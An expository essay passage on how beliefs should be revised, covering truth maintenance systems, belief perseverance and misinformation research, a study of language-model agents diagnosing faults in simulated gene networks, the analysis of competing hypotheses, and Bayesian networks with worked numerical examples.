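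De Kleer's labels can become very long when a belief follows from many different combinations of assumptions. DeCoste (1991) built a version that compresses them. Withdrawing an inference also takes a lot of computation. If the inference helped to establish a stored contradiction, the program may have to delete that contradiction, restore others that the deleted one had made redundant, and recheck every label. De Kleer recommends never withdrawing an inference directly. Instead, the problem solver should attach an extra assumption to any inference that might later need to be withdrawn, and contradict that assumption to withdraw it.

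A more serious limit is that the program can trace a contradiction only to assumptions that someone recorded. In the pump case from heart surgery, the team reasoned that no drug was flowing because the pump was off. If someone had entered this in Doyle's program as an ordinary inference, the program would have had nothing to retract, because its backtracking gives up only assumptions, never inferences or premises entered as facts. If it finds no assumption behind a contradiction, it leaves the contradiction unresolved.

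The result can be worse if the program does find an assumption. Suppose the catheter had caught on the connector at the top of the tube, and nobody had recorded the assumption that it wouldn't. The program would treat A and B as incompatible, although both are true, and would drop one of them. The record would make this over-revision look well founded.

De Kleer admits that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult, but his technique for withdrawing inferences helps somewhat. The team could have attached an assumption to the step from "the pump is off" to "no drug is flowing", saying only that this step holds, without knowing how it might fail. When the patient's blood pressure stayed low, the step would have been listed among the possible errors. But doing this for every inference would create many more assumptions and make the labels longer.

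Neither program can interpret its nodes, so the problem solver has to report when two of them conflict. The program can then trace the premises involved and withdraw what depended on them. If the conflict isn't reported, the program keeps its existing conclusions.

### Harman's objection

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that people don't keep such records and shouldn't try to. In *Change in View* (1986), he criticised what he called the foundations theory, on which people should keep track of their original justifications and give up any belief that no longer has an adequate one. According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, Harman argued that people usually can't remember why they came to believe something, so the theory absurdly implies that they should abandon most of their beliefs. He also argued that trying to remember would clutter their minds with information they don't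 need. Harman preferred a coherence theory, on which people may keep a belief until they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

Peter Gärdenfors, another philosopher, added that keeping track of every source would take far more effort than it was worth. People seldom have to withdraw a justification, he argued, so most of their beliefs will stay justified whether or not they remember why.

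Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never compared this burden with that of the alternative. In one of Gärdenfors's examples, someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then learns that it isn't raining. Whether to keep the belief about the hat depends on whether Oscar wears it only in the rain. Gärdenfors thinks that ranking beliefs by how readily the person would give them up can capture this information without a list of reasons. But the ranking would then have to change whenever the person made a new inference, and Doyle argues that updating it would probably take at least as much work as keeping the list.

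*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. But equivalent methods can take a person very different amounts of work, so the proof doesn't settle what is worth writing down.

Doyle also points out that a program needn't share the limits of human memory. People might prefer a program that reasons differently from them if using it helps them do better. Recording the reason for a belief also doesn't commit anyone to dropping the belief as soon as the reason no longer holds. A system can keep its records and consult them only when that seems worthwhile.

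Feldman thinks Harman overlooked the possibility that people often gain a new justification after losing the original one. Feldman no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him about this one. By contrast, if he believed it would be sunny for Sunday's family picnic without a forecast or any such general reason to trust the belief, he would be unjustified.

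Feldman's distinction suggests when it is worth recording what a belief rests on. A good general track record can support a belief about who is governor, but not the belief that the tube is open, which concerns one tube on one morning. The anaesthetist needs to know whether anyone checked it. Harman's objection seems right about keeping reasons for everything in one's head, but it is much weaker against a written note of why a team believes the few things its plan depends on.

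### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Harman relied partly on experiments in which people kept a belief after losing all the evidence for it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) reported two of these in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates in total. The task, which Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) also describe, was to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, regardless of her answers. They then revealed that they had decided the result at random beforehand.

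Participants understood and accepted this explanation, yet their impressions of their own ability still reflected the false result. In the second experiment, observers who watched and overheard the whole procedure, including the explanation, also kept their impressions of the participants' ability. The observers had little at stake, so pride probably isn't the only reason these impressions persisted.

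Harman took such results to show that people don't keep track of what their beliefs rest on, so they can't tell when new information undermines a belief. On his theory, it may be rational for them to keep the belief, because they don't think their reasons for it are bad.

Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that the surviving beliefs are irrational and that Harman's own theory can explain why. Under that theory, people should give up a belief once they positively believe their reasons for it are no good, and Godden thinks the experimenters' explanation puts participants in that position. His argument is persuasive for anyone who still knows that her opinion came from the false result, and a participant who was told the result was fake soon after hearing it could hardly have forgotten where her opinion came from.

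But by then the result may not have been her only reason. A woman who hears that she is good at spotting real suicide notes may remember that friends confide in her, or that she can usually tell when someone is lying. These memories are true, and the experimenters' explanation gives her no reason to doubt them. Ross and colleagues discuss biased explanation of this general kind as a possible cause of the effect. If so, a truth maintenance system would make the same mistake, because it would find a second reason for the belief and keep it. Its records would show which memories supported the belief, but not that she had looked only for ones that fitted the result.

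Some participants received a fuller explanation, which described how impressions can outlast the evidence for them. Ross and colleagues found that this generally removed participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. The explanation may have worked by making participants suspicious of the extra reasons they had found for those beliefs. It may also simply have made clearer what the experimenters expected them to say.

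### Using a claim after its correction

Johnson and Seifert's warehouse-fire experiments found something similar for a plain fact. Most readers could recall the correction but still used the retracted paint or gas in their answers. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), summarising later research in *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news*, write that corrections consistently reduce reliance on a false claim, but that people who saw both the claim and its correction still rely on the claim more than people who never saw it.

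An early correction worked no better than a late one, even though it left readers less time to draw inferences. This is some evidence against the idea that people keep an undermined belief because they have no record of the reasons for it. Without such a record, a reader who learns about the paint might infer that the smoke was toxic, and might not withdraw this inference after learning that there was no paint.

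The readers also answered the questions after they had finished the story. When they explained the fumes by burning paint, many of them may have been making a new inference from a claim even though they could remember a later message that withdrew it. Doyle's program could not do this, because a node that is out can't support a new conclusion. KevinMD's *Misinformation is endemic in our society* (2020) quotes Johnson and Seifert's remark that earlier studies had found the effect even in people who had connected the correction with the claim it concerned, which means that their failure came after they had linked the two.

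Johnson and Seifert gave some readers another cause, telling them that investigators had found evidence of arson, and these readers referred to the paint and gas much less often. Willmot, a psychologist who writes for the British Psychological Society, describes later research by Hamby and colleagues that supports this. People tend to prefer a complete account of an event to an accurate one with no cause in it, but a correction that supplies a different cause can overcome this. A truth maintenance system can leave the cause of a fire unknown, but readers seem to find that harder, especially when someone asks them to explain the fire.

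### Rival explanations

Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, say that the dominant theories explain the effect as a failure to retrieve the correction, while the false claim comes to mind easily. More recent work suggests a failure of integration, in which people never properly connect the two in memory. The two explanations have different implications for whether a correction should repeat the false claim. If retrieval is the problem, repeating the claim could make it more familiar and so more believable, but if integration is the problem, repeating it should help people notice the conflict and store the claim and correction together.

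Kemp and colleagues tested this with news headlines. In their first experiment, 93 students read real and fake headlines, then saw reminders of them, either complete or with the crucial detail missing. A fact-checked headline followed each reminder. The students later remembered the corrected details less well than details from headlines that had no earlier fake version, but complete reminders impaired their memory less than partial ones did. In a second experiment, participants saw the fake headlines fewer times and waited before seeing the corrections. This time, partial reminders improved their memory for the correct details.

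In all three of Kemp and colleagues' experiments, people remembered the truth and judged accuracy better when they could recall both the fake headline and its correction. This favours integration and is hard to reconcile with the idea that repeating a false claim always backfires. But the result could also arise because some headlines are more memorable than others, making people more likely to recall everything about them.

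Forgetting clearly matters over longer periods. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues asked 612 people to rate 16 false claims and 16 true ones from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). About two thirds then read whether each claim was true, with an explanation and a reputable source. Everyone rated the claims again immediately and a month later.

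Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured how far belief had returned by dividing its rise over the month by its fall immediately after the correction. A belief in a false claim that fell from 7 to 1 and then rose to 4 had regained three of the six points it lost, so it scored 0.5. Differences in memory for the corrections accounted for 66% of the variation in these scores. Over the month, people became four times as likely to believe a false claim because they misremembered being told it was true, but they were about as likely as before to remember the correction and believe the claim anyway.

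Belief could also affect what people report remembering. Someone who has come to believe a claim again, and can't remember what the researchers said about it, may guess that they called it true. The order of the memory and belief questions made no difference to the answers, but that doesn't rule out such guessing. Forgetting over a month can't explain why people misuse a correction they can still recall.

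Some of those people may not believe the correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) in which participants read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and later in the same story that they were not. Of the participants who remembered the correction, more than 40% didn't believe it, and they relied on the original claim about as much as people who had never seen a correction. This needn't be irrational, since both versions came from the same story and readers had little basis for trusting the later one more. But doubt about the source probably isn't the whole explanation. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, note that people often keep relying on misinformation even when the correction is clear and credible.

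Motivated reasoning may matter when the false claim concerns politics or a person's own abilities, but it is a less likely explanation when the claim is that an imaginary warehouse contained paint, since few people can have cared whether it did. People may instead use the claim deliberately because it is the best explanation they have. *To be continued*, a preprint reporting six experiments with 1,446 participants, tested this possibility against explanations based on memory. Participants frequently relied on misinformation even when they recognised it as misleading. When asked why, they said that it was relevant and helped to explain what had happened. The pattern held when the experimenters warned participants about misinformation beforehand and when they varied the credibility of the source.

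When the experimenters finally explained the study, reliance on the misinformation fell most among participants who had identified it as misleading, as we would expect if they had been choosing to use it and could choose to stop. The reasons they gave are weaker evidence, because people can invent a sensible reason for an answer after giving it. Participants who recognised a claim as misleading when an experimenter asked also may not have had this in mind while answering the earlier questions.

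The preprint proposes that people balance mental effort against uncertainty. A fire with no known cause takes more effort to think about than one caused by paint, and it leaves more unexplained. This fits the finding that offering another cause helps people give up the original belief. But the model came from these six experiments, so they aren't an independent test of it.

These explanations can all be right about different people, and a few questions would help tell them apart. Someone who says "burning paint" and can't recall the correction has probably forgotten it or never took it in. Someone who recalls it may doubt it. Those who recall it and accept it can be asked what else could have produced the fumes. A person with no answer may have been using the paint to fill a gap in their explanation, while one who immediately suggests something else may not have thought of the correction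 while answering.

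## Working out what each explanation predicts

In the catheter example, Doyle's program had a contradiction to trace only because the problem solver had already worked out that the catheter should pass. Without that prediction, the stuck catheter would not have contradicted anything. Likewise, a person can see that a result contradicts a premise only after working out what the premise predicts.

### The catheter calculation

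Suppose an anaesthetist finds the bag hard to squeeze, and gives bronchospasm a probability of 0.9 and a blocked tube 0.1. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Before trying a suction catheter, the anaesthetist works out what each explanation predicts. Bronchospasm leaves the tube clear, so the probability that the catheter won't pass is only 0.02. If the tube is blocked, that probability is 0.9 rather than 1, because a thin catheter might slip past a soft blockage.

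The catheter won't pass. This result is 45 times as probable with a blocked tube as with bronchospasm (0.9 ÷ 0.02). The odds were 9 to 1 for bronchospasm, so they become 45 to 9, or 5 to 1, for a blocked tube. The probability of a blocked tube rises from 0.1 to about 0.83.

A colleague starts with the same beliefs and sees the same catheter get stuck, but hasn't worked out any predictions. The colleague interprets the result as "ventilation is still difficult", which is true and is to be expected with bronchospasm. The colleague's probability of a blocked tube stays at 0.1.

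The same calculation shows what other observations would be worth to someone who starts at 0.1:

| Observation | Probability with bronchospasm | Probability with a blocked tube | New probability of a blocked tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is still hard to squeeze | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Drugs for bronchospasm don't help | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| The catheter won't pass | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| The catheter passes | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

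Anyone who fills in such a table before acting can see that trying the catheter is useful whatever happens.

People need to work out what the alternative explanations predict, as well as the favoured one. Someone who knows only that the catheter should pass if the problem is bronchospasm will be surprised when it sticks, but won't know what to believe instead. A catheter too thick for the tube would stick under either explanation, so its sticking shouldn't change the odds.

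### Diagnosing faults in invented gene networks

In most real cases, nobody can list everything that each possible cause would predict. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated patients. Each patient is a network of 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, with three external signals and three measurable traits. The researchers give each patient one hidden fault, either a gene fixed at high or low activity or a signal that is always on.

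A language-model agent then has 31 experiments to find the fault. It can block a gene, raise or lower its activity, or switch on a signal, and it sees how the three traits respond. It must name the fault before it tries to bring the traits back to normal, and it can't change its answer. The gene names are made up, so the agent can't rely on what it knows about real biology. Seven models each worked on 60 networks, for a total of 420 sessions.

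The agents were much better at treatment than at diagnosis. On 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored the healthy traits every time, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of the faults and Sonnet only 35%. An agent can often compensate for a fault by adjusting a different gene further along, much as the team in the pump case raised the patient's blood pressure without finding out why it was low.

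Running more experiments didn't seem to help. When Gogleva and colleagues compared sessions by the same model, those with more experiments than usual had a diagnosis rate of 0.26, against 0.29 for those with fewer. In 53 of the 60 networks, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. The researchers could check this because they knew each network completely and could simulate every possible fault and experiment, including experiments the agents never ran.

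They then checked whether the agents had seen such evidence. In 43 networks, at least one other fault would have produced nearly the same starting traits as the true fault, and some experiment could distinguish the two. In 91% of the sessions on these networks, the agent ran at least one such experiment before giving its diagnosis. Diagnostic accuracy in those sessions was only 0.30.

The evidence was rarely complicated or late. In 97% of those sessions, at least one of the informative results came from changing a single gene or signal. After first seeing one, agents typically ran 16 more experiments. But they had hardly looked for this evidence, since about 24% of their experiments could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19% of experiments picked at random.

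The 91% includes every session in which a result separated the true fault from at least one of its rivals, and these networks had 2.3 rivals on average. An agent might have seen evidence against one rival and then chosen another, so the figure doesn't mean that agents had nearly always seen evidence against the answer they gave. The researchers also identified the informative experiments using the full network, which the agents could not see. To recognise those results as informative, an agent would have had to work out how the network behaved and what each fault would do to it.

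In one run, an agent kept suspecting a gene called G008 despite evidence against it. The agent tested the gene by blocking it, raising it and lowering it. Each time, one of the traits came out closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would produce. The agent ran another 14 experiments, still diagnosed G008, and then restored the healthy traits.

None of those three results was decisive by the researchers' own standard, which requires the two predictions to differ by more than 0.10. But if each result had been twice as probable under the true fault as under the other, and their errors were independent, together they would have favoured the true fault by eight to one. The agent ran a decisive experiment only after it had submitted its diagnosis. In that experiment, a trait measured 0.60, whereas a fault in G008 predicted 0.79.

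### Supplying the predictions

To find out which part of the reasoning was failing, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models finished sets of results and varied how much help they provided. In the easiest version, a model saw one result, two possible faults and the reading that each fault predicted, and had to say which fault the result supported. In the harder versions, it read the whole log of a real session, typically 22 experiments, with less and less help. All seven models read the same logs, nearly all of which came from Opus 4.6.

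| What the models received | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One informative result, two possible faults, and what each predicts | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| A full log, two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| A full log and two possible faults | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| A full log only | 0.37 to 0.77 |
| Nothing, so that they had to run their own experiments | 0.09 to 0.58 |

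The models could find the decisive result in a long log if they had the predictions to compare it with. When the researchers assigned a model one of the two faults as its current hypothesis and showed it a result that contradicted the hypothesis, six of the seven models switched every time, and DeepSeek V3 switched in 94% of cases. A tendency to stick with the current hypothesis therefore doesn't explain the failures well.

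Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to work out the predictions themselves. There were only two faults to choose from and the models almost never answered that they couldn't tell, so guessing would have scored about 0.5. This makes the fall larger than it may look. The researchers repeated the comparison with logs from another model, Qwen 3.5, and found the same typical gap of 0.35.

Comparing a reading with two supplied numbers is easy, but deriving those numbers requires reconstructing a network of 20 genes from about two dozen experiments. Predicting the network's behavior well isn't enough for diagnosis. The researchers wrote a program that used the general equation for gene activity but had no information about how the genes were connected. It scored 0.93 at predicting the results of new experiments but only 0.10 at diagnosis. Diagnosis depends on knowing how the network would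 have behaved with a different fault, which nobody in the session observes.

The study's explanation doesn't account for all of the results. Choosing between two named faults should be much easier than picking one out of about 40, but Qwen 3.5 identified 77% of the faults from the log alone and only 53% when it also had the two candidates. DeepSeek V3 scored 51% both ways. Each score comes from only 43 cases, so chance may be part of the reason. Seeing a plausible wrong answer may also have misled the models.

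The last row of the table suggests that poor evidence was also a problem for some models. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these faults from its own experiments but 37% from the supplied logs. All seven models were well behind the best available when the study appeared, so newer models may do better.

### Results that favour neither explanation

The models did badly at recognising results that could not distinguish between the two faults. The researchers included 43 results for which the two faults predicted almost the same reading, differing by less than the measurement error. Suppose one fault predicts 0.50, the other predicts 0.52, and readings are often off by 0.05. A reading of 0.53 then gives almost no evidence about which fault is present. Models recognised such results as uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time, and usually chose whichever prediction was closer to the reading.

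When a model already had a working hypothesis, these results led it to over-revise, switching to the other fault in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases, depending on the model. A prediction therefore has to include how much the reading might vary, as well as its expected value. Without that information, an agent may drop a good premise because of noise.

### Testing a suspect in both directions

Agents correctly diagnosed the gene at fault 71% of the time when they had both raised and lowered its activity. The rate was 4% when they had changed its activity in only one direction, and zero when they had never changed it.

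If a gene is stuck at high activity, raising its activity further should do little, while lowering it may do a lot. Seeing both results would plausibly make it easier to tell a stuck gene from one that merely affects the same traits.

But this is only a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, because an agent that already suspects the right gene has good reason to test it more thoroughly. Finding out would require making randomly chosen agents test the genes they suspect in both directions. Even if the practice does help, agents can't apply it to every gene, because testing all 20 both ways takes 40 experiments and they had 31. They would still have to decide which genes to suspect, and the agent that chose G008 tested it very thoroughly even though it was the wrong gene.

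### Heuer's table

Intelligence analysts have a procedure for comparing evidence with several explanations at once. It is meant to correct a habit that Heuer describes in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book for the CIA. An analyst picks the explanation that seems most likely, checks whether the evidence fits it, and stops if it does. But most of the same evidence usually fits other explanations too.

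Heuer's procedure begins with a list of possible explanations, preferably drawn up by a group. The analyst then lists the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but didn't. For each explanation, the analyst asks, "what should I expect to be seeing or not seeing?"

The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Going row by row, the analyst marks whether each item of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and removes items that don't help to choose between them. The analyst then works down the columns, looking for reasons to reject each explanation, and provisionally accepts the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst rechecks the few items that decided the conclusion, reports how likely each explanation is, and names future observations that would change the conclusion.

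Heuer uses made-up evidence to consider whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein does not help answer the question, since he might say the same thing whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad do help, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning an attack.

Heuer also suggests replacing each mark with the probability of seeing that piece of evidence if the explanation were true. This produces the same kind of table as the one for the catheter. It leaves out how probable each explanation was to begin with.

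### What the trials found

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report different results from a single trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. The researchers randomly chose half of them to learn and use the analysis of competing hypotheses. All 50 then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 features was in each tribe. If the features are treated as independent, Bayes' rule makes the Conda the most likely tribe, at 46%.

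The method helped analysts see which evidence mattered. Mandel and colleagues compared each analyst's ratings of the 12 features with a measure of how useful the features were. The average correlation was 0.68 for analysts who used the method and 0.17 for the rest. But this didn't lead to better answers. Dhami and colleagues found that 36% of those using the method chose the right tribe, against 33% of the others. Those using the method gave slightly less accurate probabilities, though that difference could easily be chance.

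One likely reason is that the method has no step for considering how common each tribe was. Only 12% of the analysts using it took this into account, compared with 52% of the others. In the catheter example, if the anaesthetist had started with a probability of 0.99 for bronchospasm, the stuck catheter would have raised the probability of a blocked tube only to 0.31, but a table of "consistent" and "inconsistent" marks would still have favoured the blocked tube.

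Another problem is the rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. Mandel and colleagues compare an explanation that has four items strongly for it and one strongly against with another that has one item weakly for it and one weakly against. The rule favours the second. Only 5 of the 25 analysts who had learned the method followed the rule, so most seem to have disliked it.

The trial was small, and its comparison was imperfect because 16 of the 25 analysts who hadn't learned the method drew a table on their own. The trial therefore shows that the full procedure did no better than analysts' usual methods, which often include a table.

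A larger experiment also found no benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether people suspected of graffiti were gang members or street artists, using background checks and informants of varying reliability. Those who used Heuer's method were no better at combining the evidence, and were slightly less consistent when the same case came up again with the two explanations swapped. They also mishandled uninformative evidence much as the language models did. Evidence they themselves rated no better than a coin toss still moved their scores about a third as far as perfectly reliable evidence did.

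The most favourable result that Dhami and colleagues describe comes from a 2008 study by Lehner and colleagues with only 24 participants. The method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in people with no experience of analysis. It didn't reduce the bias in experienced people, who showed less of it to begin with.

In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested whether the method makes expert witnesses less inclined to favour the side that hired them. They gave 159 people who knew how to assess the credibility of testimony a summary of a child abuse case. The method made no significant difference to participants' credibility ratings or to the evidence they selected, according to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in an online library of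 reasoning methods. The entry also describes an experiment by Otzipka in 2025 in which 222 law students assessed an ambiguous homicide case. The students showed no confirmation bias for the method to reduce, but using it made them more confident in their judgements of guilt.

The method did poorly in these experiments, although intelligence agencies teach it widely. But the tribe and graffiti experiments tested how well people weigh evidence once they know what it implies. The experimenters gave participants the possible explanations, and even told the analysts how common each feature was in each tribe. The language models did badly without that kind of information. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why the method should do better on real problems, where the evidence is messier. It might do better if analysts working on real problems often fail to work out predictions at all and Heuer's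 question prompts them to try.

Whether the question helps would depend on what the person already knows. The anaesthetist who misjudged a patient's fluid could explain afterwards what the high urine output meant, so being asked at the time what too much fluid should look like might have been enough. The language models that had two named faults and a full log already had the headings and evidence for Heuer's table, but most of them still couldn't reliably fill in the cells.

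## How an observation changes beliefs several steps away

An observation often bears on a premise only through other beliefs. A driver who meets no oncoming cars may conclude that the road ahead is closed, yet never question the premise behind the route, that the map is up to date. A Bayesian network can show how much the missing cars should have lowered the driver's confidence in that premise.

### Variables, arrows and local steps

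A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. In an example from *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011), the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, either rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. No arrow joins the season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the variables in between.

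Each variable also has a table of conditional probabilities, which give the chance of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables. If all five variables have two possible values, listing the probability of every combination would take 31 numbers, but the network needs only 11.

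Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed these networks, wanted to model how people combine evidence. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 1985) argues that our short-term memory and attention are so limited that we probably reason locally, moving step by step along fixed pathways. In Pearl's scheme, each variable exchanges information only with its neighbours. If only one path connects any two variables, a single pass through the network updates every belief to the probability given by Bayes' rule. Loops make updating harder, and the pavement network has one because the season affects the pavement through both the rain and the sprinkler. One solution is to reason by cases, by working out the consequences of a dry season, doing the same for a wet season, and averaging the results.

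### The empty road

The driver's beliefs form a chain from the map to the road to the cars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the map is current with probability 0.9. The road is open with probability 0.95 if the map is current and 0.1 if it isn't. Cars come the other way with probability 0.9 if the road is open and 0.2 if it is closed, since a few people live along the road. Before looking for cars, the driver should believe the road is open with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865.

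No cars come. The probability of this is 0.8 if the road is closed and 0.1 if it is open, so the probability that the road is open falls to 0.44.

Seeing no cars should also change the belief about the map. If the map is current, the probability of seeing no cars is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.135. If the map is out of date, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73, about 5.4 times as high. The probability that the map is current should therefore fall from 0.90 to 0.62.

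A driver who stops after one step doubts the road and goes on trusting the map. This matters as soon as the driver looks for another route. Suppose the map shows a second road, with the same probabilities as the first:

| Belief | Before | After full updating | After stopping at the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first road is open | 0.865 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| The map is current | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
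| The second road is open | 0.865 | 0.63 | 0.865 |

If the driver tries three such roads and all are empty, full updating reduces the probability that the map is current to 0.05. A driver who stops at the road each time still gives it 0.90, and has three closed roads to explain separately. (The calculation assumes that nothing else, such as a public holiday, emptied all three.)

The driver can't find the mistake just by comparing the two beliefs. Putting the road at 0.44 and the map at 0.90 would be reasonable after a radio report that a tree may have fallen across the road, because a fallen tree has nothing to do with the map's age. Pearl noticed in 1985 that once there is other evidence, almost any pair of beliefs can be consistent with the strength of the link between them. His solution was to record separately how much support each belief gets from each neighbour. The driver would then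 know that the doubt about the road came from the missing cars, and so should affect the belief about the map. Pearl suggested that people use a record like this to trace their assumptions, much as Doyle's program does.

It can be sensible for an agent to stop updating early if it knows it has done so. Draper and Hanks (2013), in *Localized Partial Evaluation of Belief Networks*, describe a program that saves time by ignoring distant parts of a network, but reports a range instead of a single probability. The range narrows as the program examines more of the network. Similarly, a driver who had not yet worked out what the missing cars meant for the map could put the probability that the map is current between 0.33 (if the road is certainly closed) and 0.99 (if it is certainly open). A driver who kept saying 0.90 would be treating the calculation as finished.

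### Open and blocked paths

Evidence should affect a distant belief only if an open path joins them in the causal graph. Whether a path is open depends on the directions of its arrows and on what the agent already knows. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) sets out the rules.

In a chain, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. If the driver sees a barrier and knows that the road is closed, the probability that the map is current falls to 0.33. The missing cars can't lower it further, because they were evidence about the map only through being evidence about the road. Knowing a common cause also blocks the path between its effects. Once the driver phones the publisher and learns that the map is current, the state of the first road is no longer evidence about the second.

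Two causes of one effect behave in the opposite way. An early hour and a closed road can both explain a lack of cars, but the hour normally gives no information about whether the road is closed. It becomes relevant only when the driver learns about the lack of cars, or about something it caused, such as an empty roadside café. If the driver then notices that it is four in the morning, a closed road becomes less likely because the hour may be enough to explain the lack of cars. Statisticians call this explaining away. If cars are as rare on an open road at that hour as on a closed one, their absence is no evidence of a closure, and the probabilities for the road and the map should return to 0.865 and 0.90.

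People follow these rules only roughly. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, review many experiments and conclude that judgements usually move in the right direction but not far enough. Explaining away, for example, tends to be weaker than it should be. People are also more confident when reasoning from cause to effect than from effect to cause. In one experiment, most participants thought that a blue-eyed mother was more likely to have a blue-eyed daughter than a blue-eyed girl was to have a blue-eyed mother, although the two probabilities should be equal. Inferring from missing cars that a map is outdated takes two steps from effect to cause, the direction in which people are less confident.

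### A model of stopping early

The economists Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, turn mistakes like the driver's into a general model. Their agent knows the true network and its probabilities, observes some of the variables, and works out beliefs about the rest one at a time. The model specifies the order in which the agent considers the variables, always starting with the observed ones. It also specifies "flows", the paths along which the agent can draw an inference from one variable to another. The resulting belief is:

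p̂(x<sub>N−G</sub> | x<sub>G</sub>) = ∏<sub>i ∈ N−G</sub> p<sub>R<sub>i</sub></sub>(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>M(i)</sub>)

G is the set of observed variables and N−G is the set of unobserved ones. The formula multiplies together one probability for each unobserved variable i. M(i) is the set of variables that come before i in the order and from which the agent can infer something about i. R<sub>i</sub> is the part of the network that the agent uses to reach i. Each probability therefore comes from an ordinary Bayesian calculation that leaves out some of the evidence and some of the network.

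Suppose the driver considers the road before the map, and can reason across one link from an observation but can't reason further from an inference. The formula becomes p(road | no cars) × p(map), which gives 0.44 for the road being open and 0.90 for the map being current, as in the table. Under this formula the two beliefs are independent, so the driver assigns a probability of 0.50 to the map being current and the road being closed, when the correct figure is 0.19.

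If the driver could reason across two links from the cars, the map's probability would be correct, at 0.62. But the driver would still treat the road and the map as independent, and would give that same combination a probability of 0.35. All the probabilities come out right if the driver instead reasons from the cars to the road and then from the road to the map, even though the road's state is only inferred. Ellis and Spiegler prove more generally that an agent who neglects a direct link between two unobserved variables, in both directions, will have incorrect beliefs for almost any set of probabilities.

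Asking the driver about the next observation would expose the mistake. The driver's confidence in the map would fall to 0.33 after seeing a barrier and rise to 0.99 after seeing an open road. Weighted by how likely each sight is, these average 0.62. A Bayesian's current belief always equals the weighted average of the beliefs that the next observation might produce, but this driver's current confidence is 0.90. The driver knows how to react to either sight but has not used that knowledge to set the current belief.

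### Inferring nothing from winning

Economists call this kind of mistake a failure of contingent thinking. In *Cognitive Limitations*, Niederle and Vespa (2023) apply the term to people who choose well when someone points out the cases that matter, but badly when they have to find those cases themselves.

Ellis and Spiegler's main example is an auction with two bidders. Each has a private signal, and the object is worth the sum of the two signals. The higher bidder wins and pays the amount of the lower bid. The network is:

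own signal → own bid → result ← rival's bid ← rival's signal

Suppose signals range from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the rival bids twice their signal. A bidder with a signal of 10 might reason that the rival's signal is 50 on average, so the object is worth about 60, and bid 60. But this bid wins only if the rival's signal is below 30. When the bidder wins, the rival's signal averages 15, so the object is worth 25 and costs 30 on average. The bidder should have bid 20 to avoid this loss, which is known as the winner's curse.

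To avoid the winner's curse, a bidder has to consider what winning would imply before it happens. The correct calculation is p(result | own bid) × p(rival's bid | own bid, result) × p(rival's signal | rival's bid). Ellis and Spiegler's limited bidder can reason across two links from their own signal and bid, but cannot reason from the result or the rival's bid because they haven't observed either. They therefore calculate p(result | own bid, own signal) × p(rival's bid) × p(rival's signal), and infer nothing about the rival from winning.

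That seems too severe, because this bidder doesn't even infer from winning that the rival bid less, and so would misjudge the price as well. The model can also describe the bidder who offers 60, who is more believable. This bidder infers from winning that the rival bid less, but infers nothing from that about the rival's signal.

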